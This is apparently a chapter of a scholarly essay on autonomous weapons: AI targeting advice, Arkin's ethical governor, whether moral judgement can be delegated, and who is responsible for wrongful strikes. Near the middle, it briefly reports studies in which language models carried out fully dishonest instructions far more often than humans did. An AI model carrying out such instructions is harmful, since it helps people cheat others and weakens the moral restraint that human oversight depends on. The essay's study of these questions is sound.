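Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", features of a screen or procedure that make people think before they accept an answer. The software might withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has spent some time on the case, or show it only if she asks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on AI with such measures, though in a task about planning healthy meals.

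Asking people to answer before they hear the machine's advice is probably not enough to keep them from deferring to it. People did this in all three experiments on enemies and aircraft, and those in Holbrook's study still abandoned their own answer most of the time. Cadets and young civilians made mistakes much less often in rounds where they could compare the aircraft with a guide. The tasks and measures differ too much to prove that the guide was the reason, but the pattern fits Romeo and Conti's conclusion that verification matters. At Minab, a useful design would have shown the reviewer a recent, dated picture of the site and asked her to describe the building before it revealed the words "Revolutionary Guard facility".

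Such a procedure takes time, though perhaps less than the pace of the campaign suggests. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets is 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Ten minutes is much too short to fully assess the danger to civilians, but it is long enough to see a football pitch. For buildings and other fixed targets, an independent look before approval therefore depends mostly on staff and priorities, but extra reviewers would not help a ship's crew under missile attack.

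## Can moral judgement be delegated to a machine?

Commanders routinely delegate parts of their decisions, and nobody objects when a computer calculates a gun's elevation. Schwarz's fourth premise concerns only the moral part of a decision to kill, which she holds cannot be delegated to a machine, however well the machine performs. Whether she is right depends on which part of the decision the machine takes over.

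### Carrying out, classifying and evaluating

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a tank parked beside a farmhouse. She delegates *carrying out* if she has chosen the tank and a missile steers itself to it. She delegates *classifying* if software tells her whether the object in the picture is a tank or a tractor. That question has a right answer, which anyone could check by inspecting the object. She delegates *evaluating* if software tells her whether the deaths of the family in the farmhouse would be excessive in relation to the value of destroying the tank. There is no such check for this judgement, and two experienced military lawyers might agree on every fact and still give different answers.

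Classifying people requires more judgement than classifying tanks. Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether a civilian who drives ammunition to the front is taking a direct part in the fighting. The level of confidence required before software labels the driver a participant also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin uses "delegation" in a way that covers all three. He writes that, to a roboticist, lethal autonomy is just "the delegation of decision-making to a machine" that a human has programmed. He compares the machine to a soldier, who also attacks only in support of a mission that someone else has set. The comparison is harmless when applied to carrying out a decision, but his critics dispute whether it holds for evaluation.

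### A limit of five civilian deaths

Suppose an enemy mortar in the courtyard of an apartment block is shelling a company of soldiers as they cross a river. Before the operation, their commander set her armed drones to attack any mortar if the software predicted no more than five civilian deaths. The software predicts four, so a drone attacks.

Now suppose the drone finds the same mortar at four in the afternoon. The company crossed hours ago, and the mortar crew has run out of shells and is packing up. The software still estimates four deaths, so the drone still attacks. The attack would now bring hardly any military advantage, but the commander's limit covers only the harm, which is one side of the proportionality test.

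She made a moral judgement when she decided that silencing a mortar is generally worth up to five civilian lives. By setting that limit, she made the judgement earlier, when she knew less about this mortar and this block. She can improve the rule by adding conditions, such as requiring that the mortar has fired in the last ten minutes. Each condition brings the rule closer to what she would decide on the spot, but she has to think of it in advance.

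The estimate of four deaths also contains a judgement. Engineers might define it as the chance that people are present multiplied by their number:

1.0 × 4 = 4

0.1 × 40 = 4

Suppose that in one case four people are certainly in the courtyard, and in another there is a one in ten chance that forty people are sheltering in the basement. A rule based on the average number of people at risk treats the two cases alike, because the average is four in both. A commander might accept the first risk but want somebody to check the basement before accepting the second. Whoever based the rule on the average instead of the worst case made that decision for her.

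A limit can also trigger human judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners had to seek approval from the Secretary of Defense for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians, and commanders still had to judge the strikes below that number. A drone that has lost contact with its base cannot refer a strike to anyone. It can only attack or hold fire, and whoever set its limit has already made that decision.

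### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin thought a machine could apply much more than a single number. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army Research Office, described a prototype "ethical governor". They took the name from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Unlike a learned classifier, it follows rules that people have written:

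1. The sensors report what the target is and how certain they are. If the certainty is below the level set for the mission, the governor blocks the attack, and the drone may move to get a better view.
2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the orders for the mission. A single violation, such as a target too close to a cemetery, blocks the attack.
3. It looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, the drone does not fire.
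4. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries every position from which the drone could release it, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from the rest.
5. It compares the lowest estimate with a table of acceptable harm. If the harm is too great, it tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

The drone may fire only if two numerical conditions hold, λ ≥ τ and h ≤ H(n). Here λ is the certainty about the target, τ is the certainty the mission requires, h is the lowest harm the program can find, and H(n) is the harm allowed at military necessity n.

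Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it counted the cemetery as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack.

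The program did not judge whether those deaths would be excessive. The table has five levels of military necessity, and it allows no civilian harm at level 1, a low amount at level 2 and a high amount at level 5. People chose these values, which the team describes as purely hypothetical, and people also judged that the convoy belonged at level 2. The team calls the necessity of hitting targets in the area "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another. The inconsistency hardly matters in a demonstration, but the table would have allowed medium harm if the convoy had been put at level 3.

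The governor therefore applies a moral evaluation that it did not make. It also relies on the sensors to get the facts right in war, which Arkin's team calls a major assumption. On unfamiliar terrain, Shaya's network would have given the governor mostly wrong labels, and the governor would have applied its rules to them.

Arkin defends such machines on moral grounds by comparing them with real soldiers. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) summarises his argument that robots would feel no anger, fear or frustration, could take in more information, and could be more cautious about harming bystanders. Arkin adds that a robot need not protect itself. At a checkpoint, a frightened soldier might shoot at a car whose driver has misunderstood the signal to stop, while a robot could wait and risk being blown up.

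Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from an official US Army survey of troops in the Iraq war. About a tenth reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* takes the survey as support for Arkin and stresses that a robot would only have to be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect.

That is a fair standard, but the survey does not show how often an armed robot would kill unlawfully among civilians, and a robot that feels no anger could still mistake a pipe for a rifle. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, points out that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires, which machines have generally been unable to do. For example, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea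 or in the air. The rule's effect depends entirely on the meaning of "reasonable", which people learn by living in a community that uses the word. Schieman regards this as a hard engineering problem but does not claim that it is unsolvable.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Three American philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, made the stronger claim in 2015 that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement even in principle. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their argument like this:

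1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however careful the code, would sometimes seem wrong. For example, soldiers must not fire on an ambulance unless the enemy is using it to carry weapons to the front. But that exception needs its own exception, because a rifle that medics have taken from a wounded man does not count. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that good moral judgement uses general principles at all. Purves and his colleagues add that even philosophers who believe in principles, such as John Stuart Mill, accept that applying them takes judgement.

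Danaher replies mainly to the first premise. He argues that a programmer does not have to write down moral principles if the machine can work out its own from many examples, much as an image network learns to recognise a T-72 tank without being given a definition. He also thinks it rash to base a ban on claims about what AI can never do, since such claims tend to be proved wrong.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, denies that learning from examples solves the problem. He relies on Alan Turing's proof that no single program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti concludes that moral reasoning is computationally intractable for machines that infer their principles from cases. Turing's proof is sound, but it does not seem to support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a single method that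 works for all programs, but a particular program may still reach an answer every time. An engineer can also make a weapon hold fire if it has not reached an answer in time. That would be a safety rule and not a moral conclusion, but soldiers also run out of time to think and have to act on the thinking they have done.

The argument depends largely on what "codifiable" means. If a code is a list of principles that people can read, learned systems do not need one, and the first premise is false. If any set of step-by-step instructions counts as a code, then a trained network is already a code, and the second premise becomes the claim that no computation could match human moral judgement. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions* (Bellaby, 2021) takes a related view, arguing that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. The broader claim about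 all computation may be true, but it depends on an unsettled theory of the mind, which is a weak basis for weapons policy.

### Moral judgements by language models

Language models are the most direct test of Danaher's reply so far. A model answers moral questions by drawing on what it learned from an enormous amount of text, including much of what people have written about right and wrong. Developers also train models towards written guidelines, but a model does not look up a rule to answer a moral question.

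Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from the model GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the ethics column in the New York Times. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings do not show that the advice is right, because participants may have been responding partly to its tone and fluency.

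Consistency is easier to test. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several language models moral dilemmas in two wordings, so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A targeting adviser with this fault would tend to say "no" whether an officer asked if she should fire or if she should hold fire. In some dilemmas, the models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced the lean towards "no" to the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to reduce it.

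A model may also give good answers by imitation. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that tests should check whether a model's answer depends on the morally relevant facts of a case, as well as whether it is acceptable. This is close to the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A model would pass if its advice changed when children entered a target building but stayed the same when somebody reworded the question.

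None of this research concerned war. The models in the 2025 studies are also several generations old, so current ones may well be more consistent. An army could test a current model's consistency by rewording a thousand practice cases and counting how often its advice changed.

Moral judgements are harder to check than object labels. When Shaya's network labelled a picture "T-72", the label could be checked against the actual vehicle. There is no comparable way to check whether civilian harm was excessive. Suppose that three officers judge 1,000 past strikes, disagree about 150 of them, and settle those by majority vote. A network trained on their verdicts learns to predict how these officers vote. If they gave too little weight to civilians in enemy towns, the network will reproduce that error, and an accuracy of 99% would mean only that its outputs match their verdicts in 99% of cases.

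Human staff officers also learn from precedent and pick up their teachers' prejudices. But an officer may come to think the precedents are wrong and argue with her superiors about it. A language model can produce such an argument if asked. Haas and colleagues want researchers to test questions such as whether it would raise the point unprompted and for good reasons.

Language models therefore weaken the codifiability argument as a proof that machines could never make moral judgements, but they do not yet provide grounds for trusting a machine to judge proportionality.

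### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a machine that always gave the right answer. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army. He obeys every rule and kills only people he is allowed to kill, but moral reasons mean nothing to him. Most people would feel uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. The three philosophers think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has no beliefs or attitudes and so cannot act for moral reasons. They hold that people who fight wars should act for moral reasons.

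They consider this a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh. Danaher shows how easily that might happen by comparing a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and picks a wrong target 20% of the time. The machine has no moral reasons but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time, so over 100 attacks it would hit 15 fewer wrong targets. It is hard to see why the people at those targets should die so that their attacker can have better reasons.

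Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, objects that the argument compares the machine with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. He would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also calls the argument unsound.

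Another reply is that the reasons can belong to the person who uses the weapon. Nobody objects to a torpedo for lacking reasons, because the captain who fires it has them. Purves and his colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike an ordinary one, chooses whom to kill. The right-reasons argument is strongest where the user has left most to the software. When an officer sends a loitering munition over empty sea to look for warships, her reasons for attacking cover any ship it is likely to find. When she sends one over a town, she may have a reason to attack fighters, but she has none for killing the particular man the classifier picks out.

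It also counts against replacing ordinary landmines with ones that could recognise civilians and spare them, because only the new mines would select their targets. The three philosophers accept this awkward consequence, but reply that the lives saved could still justify the change.

### Killing and human dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different objection. A summary of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* states that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that when he presented the report, he said that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, and that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter".

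The philosopher Peter Asaro had already defended a ban on similar grounds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He describes automation as dehumanising lethal decisions, and thinks armies and individuals have a duty not to authorise a machine to start using lethal force by itself. He also thinks the law of war, including the principles of distinction and proportionality, implicitly requires human judgement. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, reports that Human Rights Watch and some states have adopted versions of the dignity argument.

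A sniper who kills a sentry has looked at a human being and could have decided not to shoot. An autonomous weapon that fires because the sentry's image passed a threshold kills him without anyone considering him. Heyns and Asaro think killing him this way treats him as less than a person, even though he dies in both cases.

Critics reply that modern war is full of such deaths. Gunners fire shells at people they never see, and a cruise missile does not recognise anyone's humanity. Sharkey (2018), who is herself concerned about autonomous weapons, notes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents of these weapons have had difficulty explaining why it should matter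 much to a fighter's rights whether a machine or a person kills him. The concession is notable because two of them helped to write the right-reasons argument.

Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of the objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, whether the killing shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Such conventions can matter a great deal. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse, for example, do something terrible even though he feels nothing. But people can change their conventions, so an objection that rests on one may not last.

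The philosopher Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point study) argues that dignity can sometimes count in favour of autonomous weapons. In an article in Lucas, Syse and colleagues' *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), he imagines an officer in a just war who must capture an important position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians as well as fighters, but she also has futuristic machines that tell the two apart very reliably. Kahn thinks that respect for dignity permits her to use the machines, and requires her to if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. He reaches the same verdict when she has better soldiers who are still less accurate than the machines.

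Leonard Kahn takes seriously the worry that using robots to kill people shows contempt for them. Few people would mind if a university sent a robot to kill the rats in a derelict building, and using one on people seems to treat them like the rats. He grants, for the sake of argument, that this insults the fighters it kills. But he considers failing to protect civilians a graver violation, because death or injury takes away a person's ability to direct her own life, while an insult does not. When the two conflict, he thinks avoiding the graver violation should take priority. He admits that he asserts this ranking without fully defending it.

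A supporter of a ban could reject the ranking, but would then have to explain to the civilians why the dignity of enemy fighters mattered more than the civilians' own lives. A better answer is that Kahn's machines do not exist. He wrote in 2022 that there were few if any settings where one could expect such weapons to distinguish targets better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. His cases are good evidence against the view that dignity always forbids autonomous weapons, but they do not justify using any particular weapon. A government might also accept his cases and still support a ban, if it expected commanders to claim the exception far more often than it applied.

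### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of dispassion* that autonomous weapons make killing systematic in a way that wears down the moral restraint of the people who use them. They argue that such weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as those who die, and that this dehumanisation combines with authorisation and routinisation. The psychologist Herbert Kelman used the same three terms to explain massacres. Authorisation means that people stop judging an act for themselves because an institution has approved it. Routinisation means that they do it so often, and in such small steps, that they no longer notice what it is. If one officer updates a list, another sets a threshold and a third launches the drones, perhaps none of them will feel that they decided to kill anybody.

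Systematic killing does not require autonomous weapons, since armies have carried it out with rifles and machetes. A good governor might even stop a machine from taking part. Renic and Schwarz reply that the case for more humane autonomous weapons too often relies on an abstract and idealised picture of them. This matters in Arkin's design, where changing the prohibitions that encode the law of war requires a special two-key permission. That is a sensible precaution against a rogue officer, but nothing in the governor will stop the keyholders if both want a massacre. A massacre with rifles, by contrast, needs many willing soldiers, and some of them may refuse.

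Distance alone does not seem to make killing easy. Writing for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson reports that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, and that many suffer long-term mental health problems like those of soldiers in traditional combat. He concludes that arguments about the absence of human emotion are too simple. But pilots can form these bonds because they watch their targets. If software searches for the target, follows it and fires, there may be no one watching, so the experience of drone pilots is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

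The best experimental evidence on how delegation affects people comes from research on cheating. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting them. Only 12% to 16% asked for full honesty when they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. People seem more willing to have a machine cheat when they don't have to tell it to explicitly.

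In other studies in the series, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These experiments took place outside the military, with small amounts of money at stake and participants who had no rules of engagement, superiors or fear of prosecution. The results do suggest a hypothesis that an army could test: a commander who would never order a strike on a crowded street might still cause one by setting a slider towards "speed" and away from "caution".

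The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that soldiers will no longer learn moral judgement if machines take over their decisions, a danger she calls moral deskilling. On her account, people develop moral judgement as they develop other skills, by practising it in real situations and living with the results. A lieutenant who has decided twenty times at a checkpoint whether to hold fire has learned something that she would not learn by supervising robots. Fifteen years later, she may be the colonel who sets the robots' limits on civilian harm. If machines only apply evaluations that people made earlier, as Arkin's governor does, the quality of those people's judgement matters a great deal.

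Sigurd Hovd, in the same collection as Leonard Kahn, offers a partial reply. According to the editorial by Lucas and colleagues, he argues that military virtues depend on professional roles and institutions, which makes institutional structures the most likely source of deskilling. If he is right, an army could use autonomous weapons and still keep its officers practised in moral judgement, for instance by rotating them through posts where they make such decisions themselves. Both arguments are largely conceptual. Moral skill is hard to measure, and neither argument establishes how much of it soldiers would lose.

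### Does the objection reach software that only advises?

Schwarz includes identifying potential targets among the tasks that people abdicate when they solve them with AI, and she thinks this is true "even with a human in a position of control".

Some of the arguments do not support a conclusion this broad. The right-reasons and dignity arguments are about who or what does the killing. If an officer examines the evidence herself and decides to strike, she acts on her own reasons and has given the target's death the deliberation that Heyns asks for. The duty Asaro describes concerns the authority to start using force, which a person keeps when using decision-support software.

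The worries about routine and lost skill also apply when a machine only gives advice. A targeting officer who approves a machine's recommendations all day may get no more practice in moral judgement than one who supervises an autonomous weapon. Giordano and Annett (2026) warn in *Controlling Command* that AI's illusion of precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement. They want AI to complement human judgement, and would authorise systems for combat only if they can explain their reasoning clearly.

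The subject of the software's advice also matters. Suppose one program shows the officer an estimate of four civilian deaths and reports that nobody has checked the basement and that the mortar last fired three hours ago. Another shows a green label that reads "proportionate". The first program leaves her to decide whether the deaths would be excessive, while the label already gives an answer. If she accepts the label without weighing the harm herself, she has delegated a moral judgement, even though the weapon cannot fire without her. An explanation of the label would help her challenge it, but she would still have to decide whether the program had given the right weight to each life.

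A framework that reserves moral judgement for people can allow the first program, but it would contradict itself if it also let officers act on the second program's verdict alone. This line is harder to draw for software that ranks targets. As with the ranked households, the order already contains judgements that the officer did not make, such as whether a bridge should rank lower because people live near it.

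## Who is responsible when control is only partial?

An officer who accepts a machine's ranking of targets did not make the judgements behind it, yet the frameworks hold that people remain responsible for the strike. At the UN weapons talks in March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the delegates still place accountability with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a system. That list includes nearly everyone involved and leaves open how much each should be responsible for.

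A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives a recommendation to strike at 02:47. The recommendation comes from software supplied by an ally, which reports a confidence of 0.94. People she has never met spent sixteen hours recording the pattern of life around the target. She has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for her legal adviser. The strike goes well in the article, but suppose the software had marked the wrong house and the strike had killed a family of five.

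### How a responsibility gap arises

Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be held responsible but nobody fairly can be. Matthias argues that a person is responsible for an act only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the user gains this knowledge and choice from the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no user expects that.

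Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, uses them to estimate how difficult the next stretch will be, and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover relied on data it collected on Mars after he had finished. Since neither of them could have predicted the result, Matthias thinks it unjust to blame either.

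Most of Matthias's argument applies to systems that keep learning in use, not to target classifiers with frozen weights. But he also points out that trained networks are opaque, which is true of frozen ones too.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's later policy paper, takes the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try. His argument comes to this:

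1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of the system's limits, or if it makes choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander is not responsible for choices that her orders did not determine.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
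5. So nobody is responsible for deaths that result from the weapon's own choices, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect for the people an army kills requires, at a minimum, that someone answer for their deaths. An army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its victims like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He acknowledges that an army could simply declare the commander responsible, which would satisfy the relatives but might punish an officer for something she could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who sends it.

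Sparrow does not say this of existing weapons, which he compares with artillery, where a gunner accepts the risk of stray shells when she fires. He also thinks that human approval of each attack avoids the difficulty for a while, but that it returns when a fighter pilot relies on software that marks each object on his display as friend or foe. If the mark is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is still responsible for the result, and the officer with ninety seconds is in much the same position.

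### Responsibility for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does have control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it might have attacked another target or none. But she does control whether people in the area are at risk of a wrongful attack, since the risk exists only if she sends the drone. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to ground part of her responsibility, provided she had a real choice about sending it.

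Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose a commander adopts the ninety-second procedure for 200 strikes, knowing that about one approval in 20 is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 approvals are right is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about 1 in 28,000. She cannot tell which houses will be the wrong ones, but she can expect about ten of them. Matthias had dismissed statistics of this kind. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he wrote, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That seems right about one lift on one afternoon. The commander, however, chose a procedure for 200 strikes, and the statistic describes what she chose.

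Himmelreich's definition oddly implies that the officer controls this particular strike more fully than her commander does, because her approval or refusal determines whether the house is destroyed. She does not, however, know who is inside. Himmelreich sets the knowledge condition aside to concentrate on control, but most of the difficulty in the officer's case comes from what she doesn't know.

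Every commander who orders a bombardment controls a risk to civilians, but controlling a risk does not by itself wrong anyone. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) offer a test of when it is fair to impose a risk. They first criticize Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult fully controls them but too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed. Giving a deadly task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, and they think the same is true of giving it to a machine.

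Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon is nearly always right. One proposal uses the engineering idea of tolerance, which is how reliable a thing must be, given its value and how bad its failure would be. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge rated for 5 tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to survive that flood would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. For weapons, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it and commanders would stay within the approved uses. If they all did their part and some civilians still died, nobody would be blameworthy, though somebody might still owe compensation.

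Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use. That depends on how the risk is shared out. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Concentrate the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
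| Reduce it unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Concentrating the risk saves 29 lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die, without their consent. Reducing the risk unequally leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, because the army's soldiers avoid the risk of combat altogether and enemy civilians face less danger than human troops would have caused. The remaining danger must also be as low as the technology allows.

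This test concerns the total danger to civilians, which an army could easily confuse with its error rate. Suppose human staff would have ordered 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong target in one of every ten, or 100 times. If software halves that error rate but lets the army strike 3,000 times, it will hit the wrong target 150 times. This is a realistic danger at the speeds armies now want from targeting software, and an army that reported only its lower error rate would not notice that it had failed the test.

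In 2025, the philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argued that unpredictability does not necessarily make it unacceptable to use a weapon under some restricted conditions, even if the weapon learns by itself.

Applying the test to the family in the wrong house requires a standard set beforehand. The Cove complains that published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to a commander who acts on an AI recommendation within ninety seconds. Without one, nobody can show that the army had reason to tolerate this kind of error. Simpson and Müller would look for responsibility first among the authorities who failed to set the standard.

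### Accepting or sharing responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war, but deny that this person must have controlled the action. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. Similarly, a loan's guarantor owes the money if the borrower fails to repay, even though she never spent any of it.

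The proposal could help in practice, because a general who had signed such a commitment might insist on better tests. Her promise can create a duty to explain, compensate or resign, but it cannot make her guilty of a malfunction she did everything possible to prevent, so jailing her for it would be the injustice Sparrow fears. The promise must also be made freely, by someone who can keep the weapon out of service. A lieutenant who signs a form on her first day in the targeting cell probably meets neither condition.

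Lucas and colleagues report that Patrick Taylor Smith proposes an understanding of collective responsibility for what AI does. It is meant to resolve responsibility gaps and the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible. The strike on the school in Minab looks like such a case. If the officials' account is right, the American military as a whole had information that the people choosing the target lacked.

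A group can therefore meet the knowledge condition even if none of the people who acted meets it. It can also apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. But nobody can imprison a group, and a finding that everyone was responsible may leave each member believing she was not. Collective responsibility works best when it supplements individual responsibility, covering the part of a failure that no one person could have prevented.

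Two other replies concern the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Michael Robillard, argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair answer, because children make decisions for which adults should not fully blame them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, by contrast, considers whether the robot itself might be a proper subject of punishment. That possibility matters little for present systems, because erasing the classifier that marked the wrong house would be sensible maintenance but would not give the relatives someone to hold responsible.

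### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that institutions will find someone to blame too easily. A human operator may take the blame for a failure in a system they could barely influence, which protects the system and the people who built it. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

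One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had given them a misleading light.

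An operator in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake, but the blame she receives is out of proportion to what she could have done about it. The officer who had ninety seconds to decide is easy to single out, because the log records her name, the time and her approval. The people who chose the software, the time limit and the confidence threshold made their decisions months earlier and in committees, so they are harder to identify.

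A rule that the person who approves a strike is responsible for it can make this worse. It lets investigators name a culprit before they have asked who had the power to prevent the error, which gives the officer's superiors less reason to look for other causes. The rule may also change how she reviews recommendations. If she rejects one with a score of 0.94 and the target turns out to be a rocket crew, she alone made the decision to disagree. If she accepts it and it is wrong, she can at least cite the score. An officer who worries about her own position might therefore defer more to the machine. No experiment described above tested this, but an army could, by telling some reviewers that it would hold them personally responsible and comparing their decisions with those of others.

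In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's choice, not from the technology. He worries that layers of computation and procedure become a "moral car wash" for leaders, who come to see violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. Senior people can then plead that they lacked knowledge or control, while operators with no practical ability to intervene are held accountable.

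His remedy is to insist on the responsibility of command, as navies do. The US Navy may relieve a captain whose ship collides with another vessel through negligence, even if she was asleep in her cabin at the time. Filler explains that the navy removes captains who fail to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Himmelreich quotes a similar US Army rule that commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do".

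The captain's rule seems fair for reasons that do not apply to the officer in the targeting cell. The captain trained the watch, wrote the standing orders and could have stayed on the bridge. She knew the rule when she accepted command, and the usual penalty is losing her post. The officer did not train the model, had no say in the time limit and may not be able to question the ally's analysts. Strict responsibility is easier to defend the more a person can shape the system beforehand, so it is fairer for people near the top of the chain of command than for the officer at the keyboard.

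### Commanders and states in law

International law already makes commanders answer for some acts that they did not order. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions deals with this in Articles 86 and 87, which The Cove also cites. Courts convict a superior under the doctrine of command responsibility if three conditions hold:

- she had effective control over the people who committed a crime;
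- she knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing it or about to;
- she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those who committed it.

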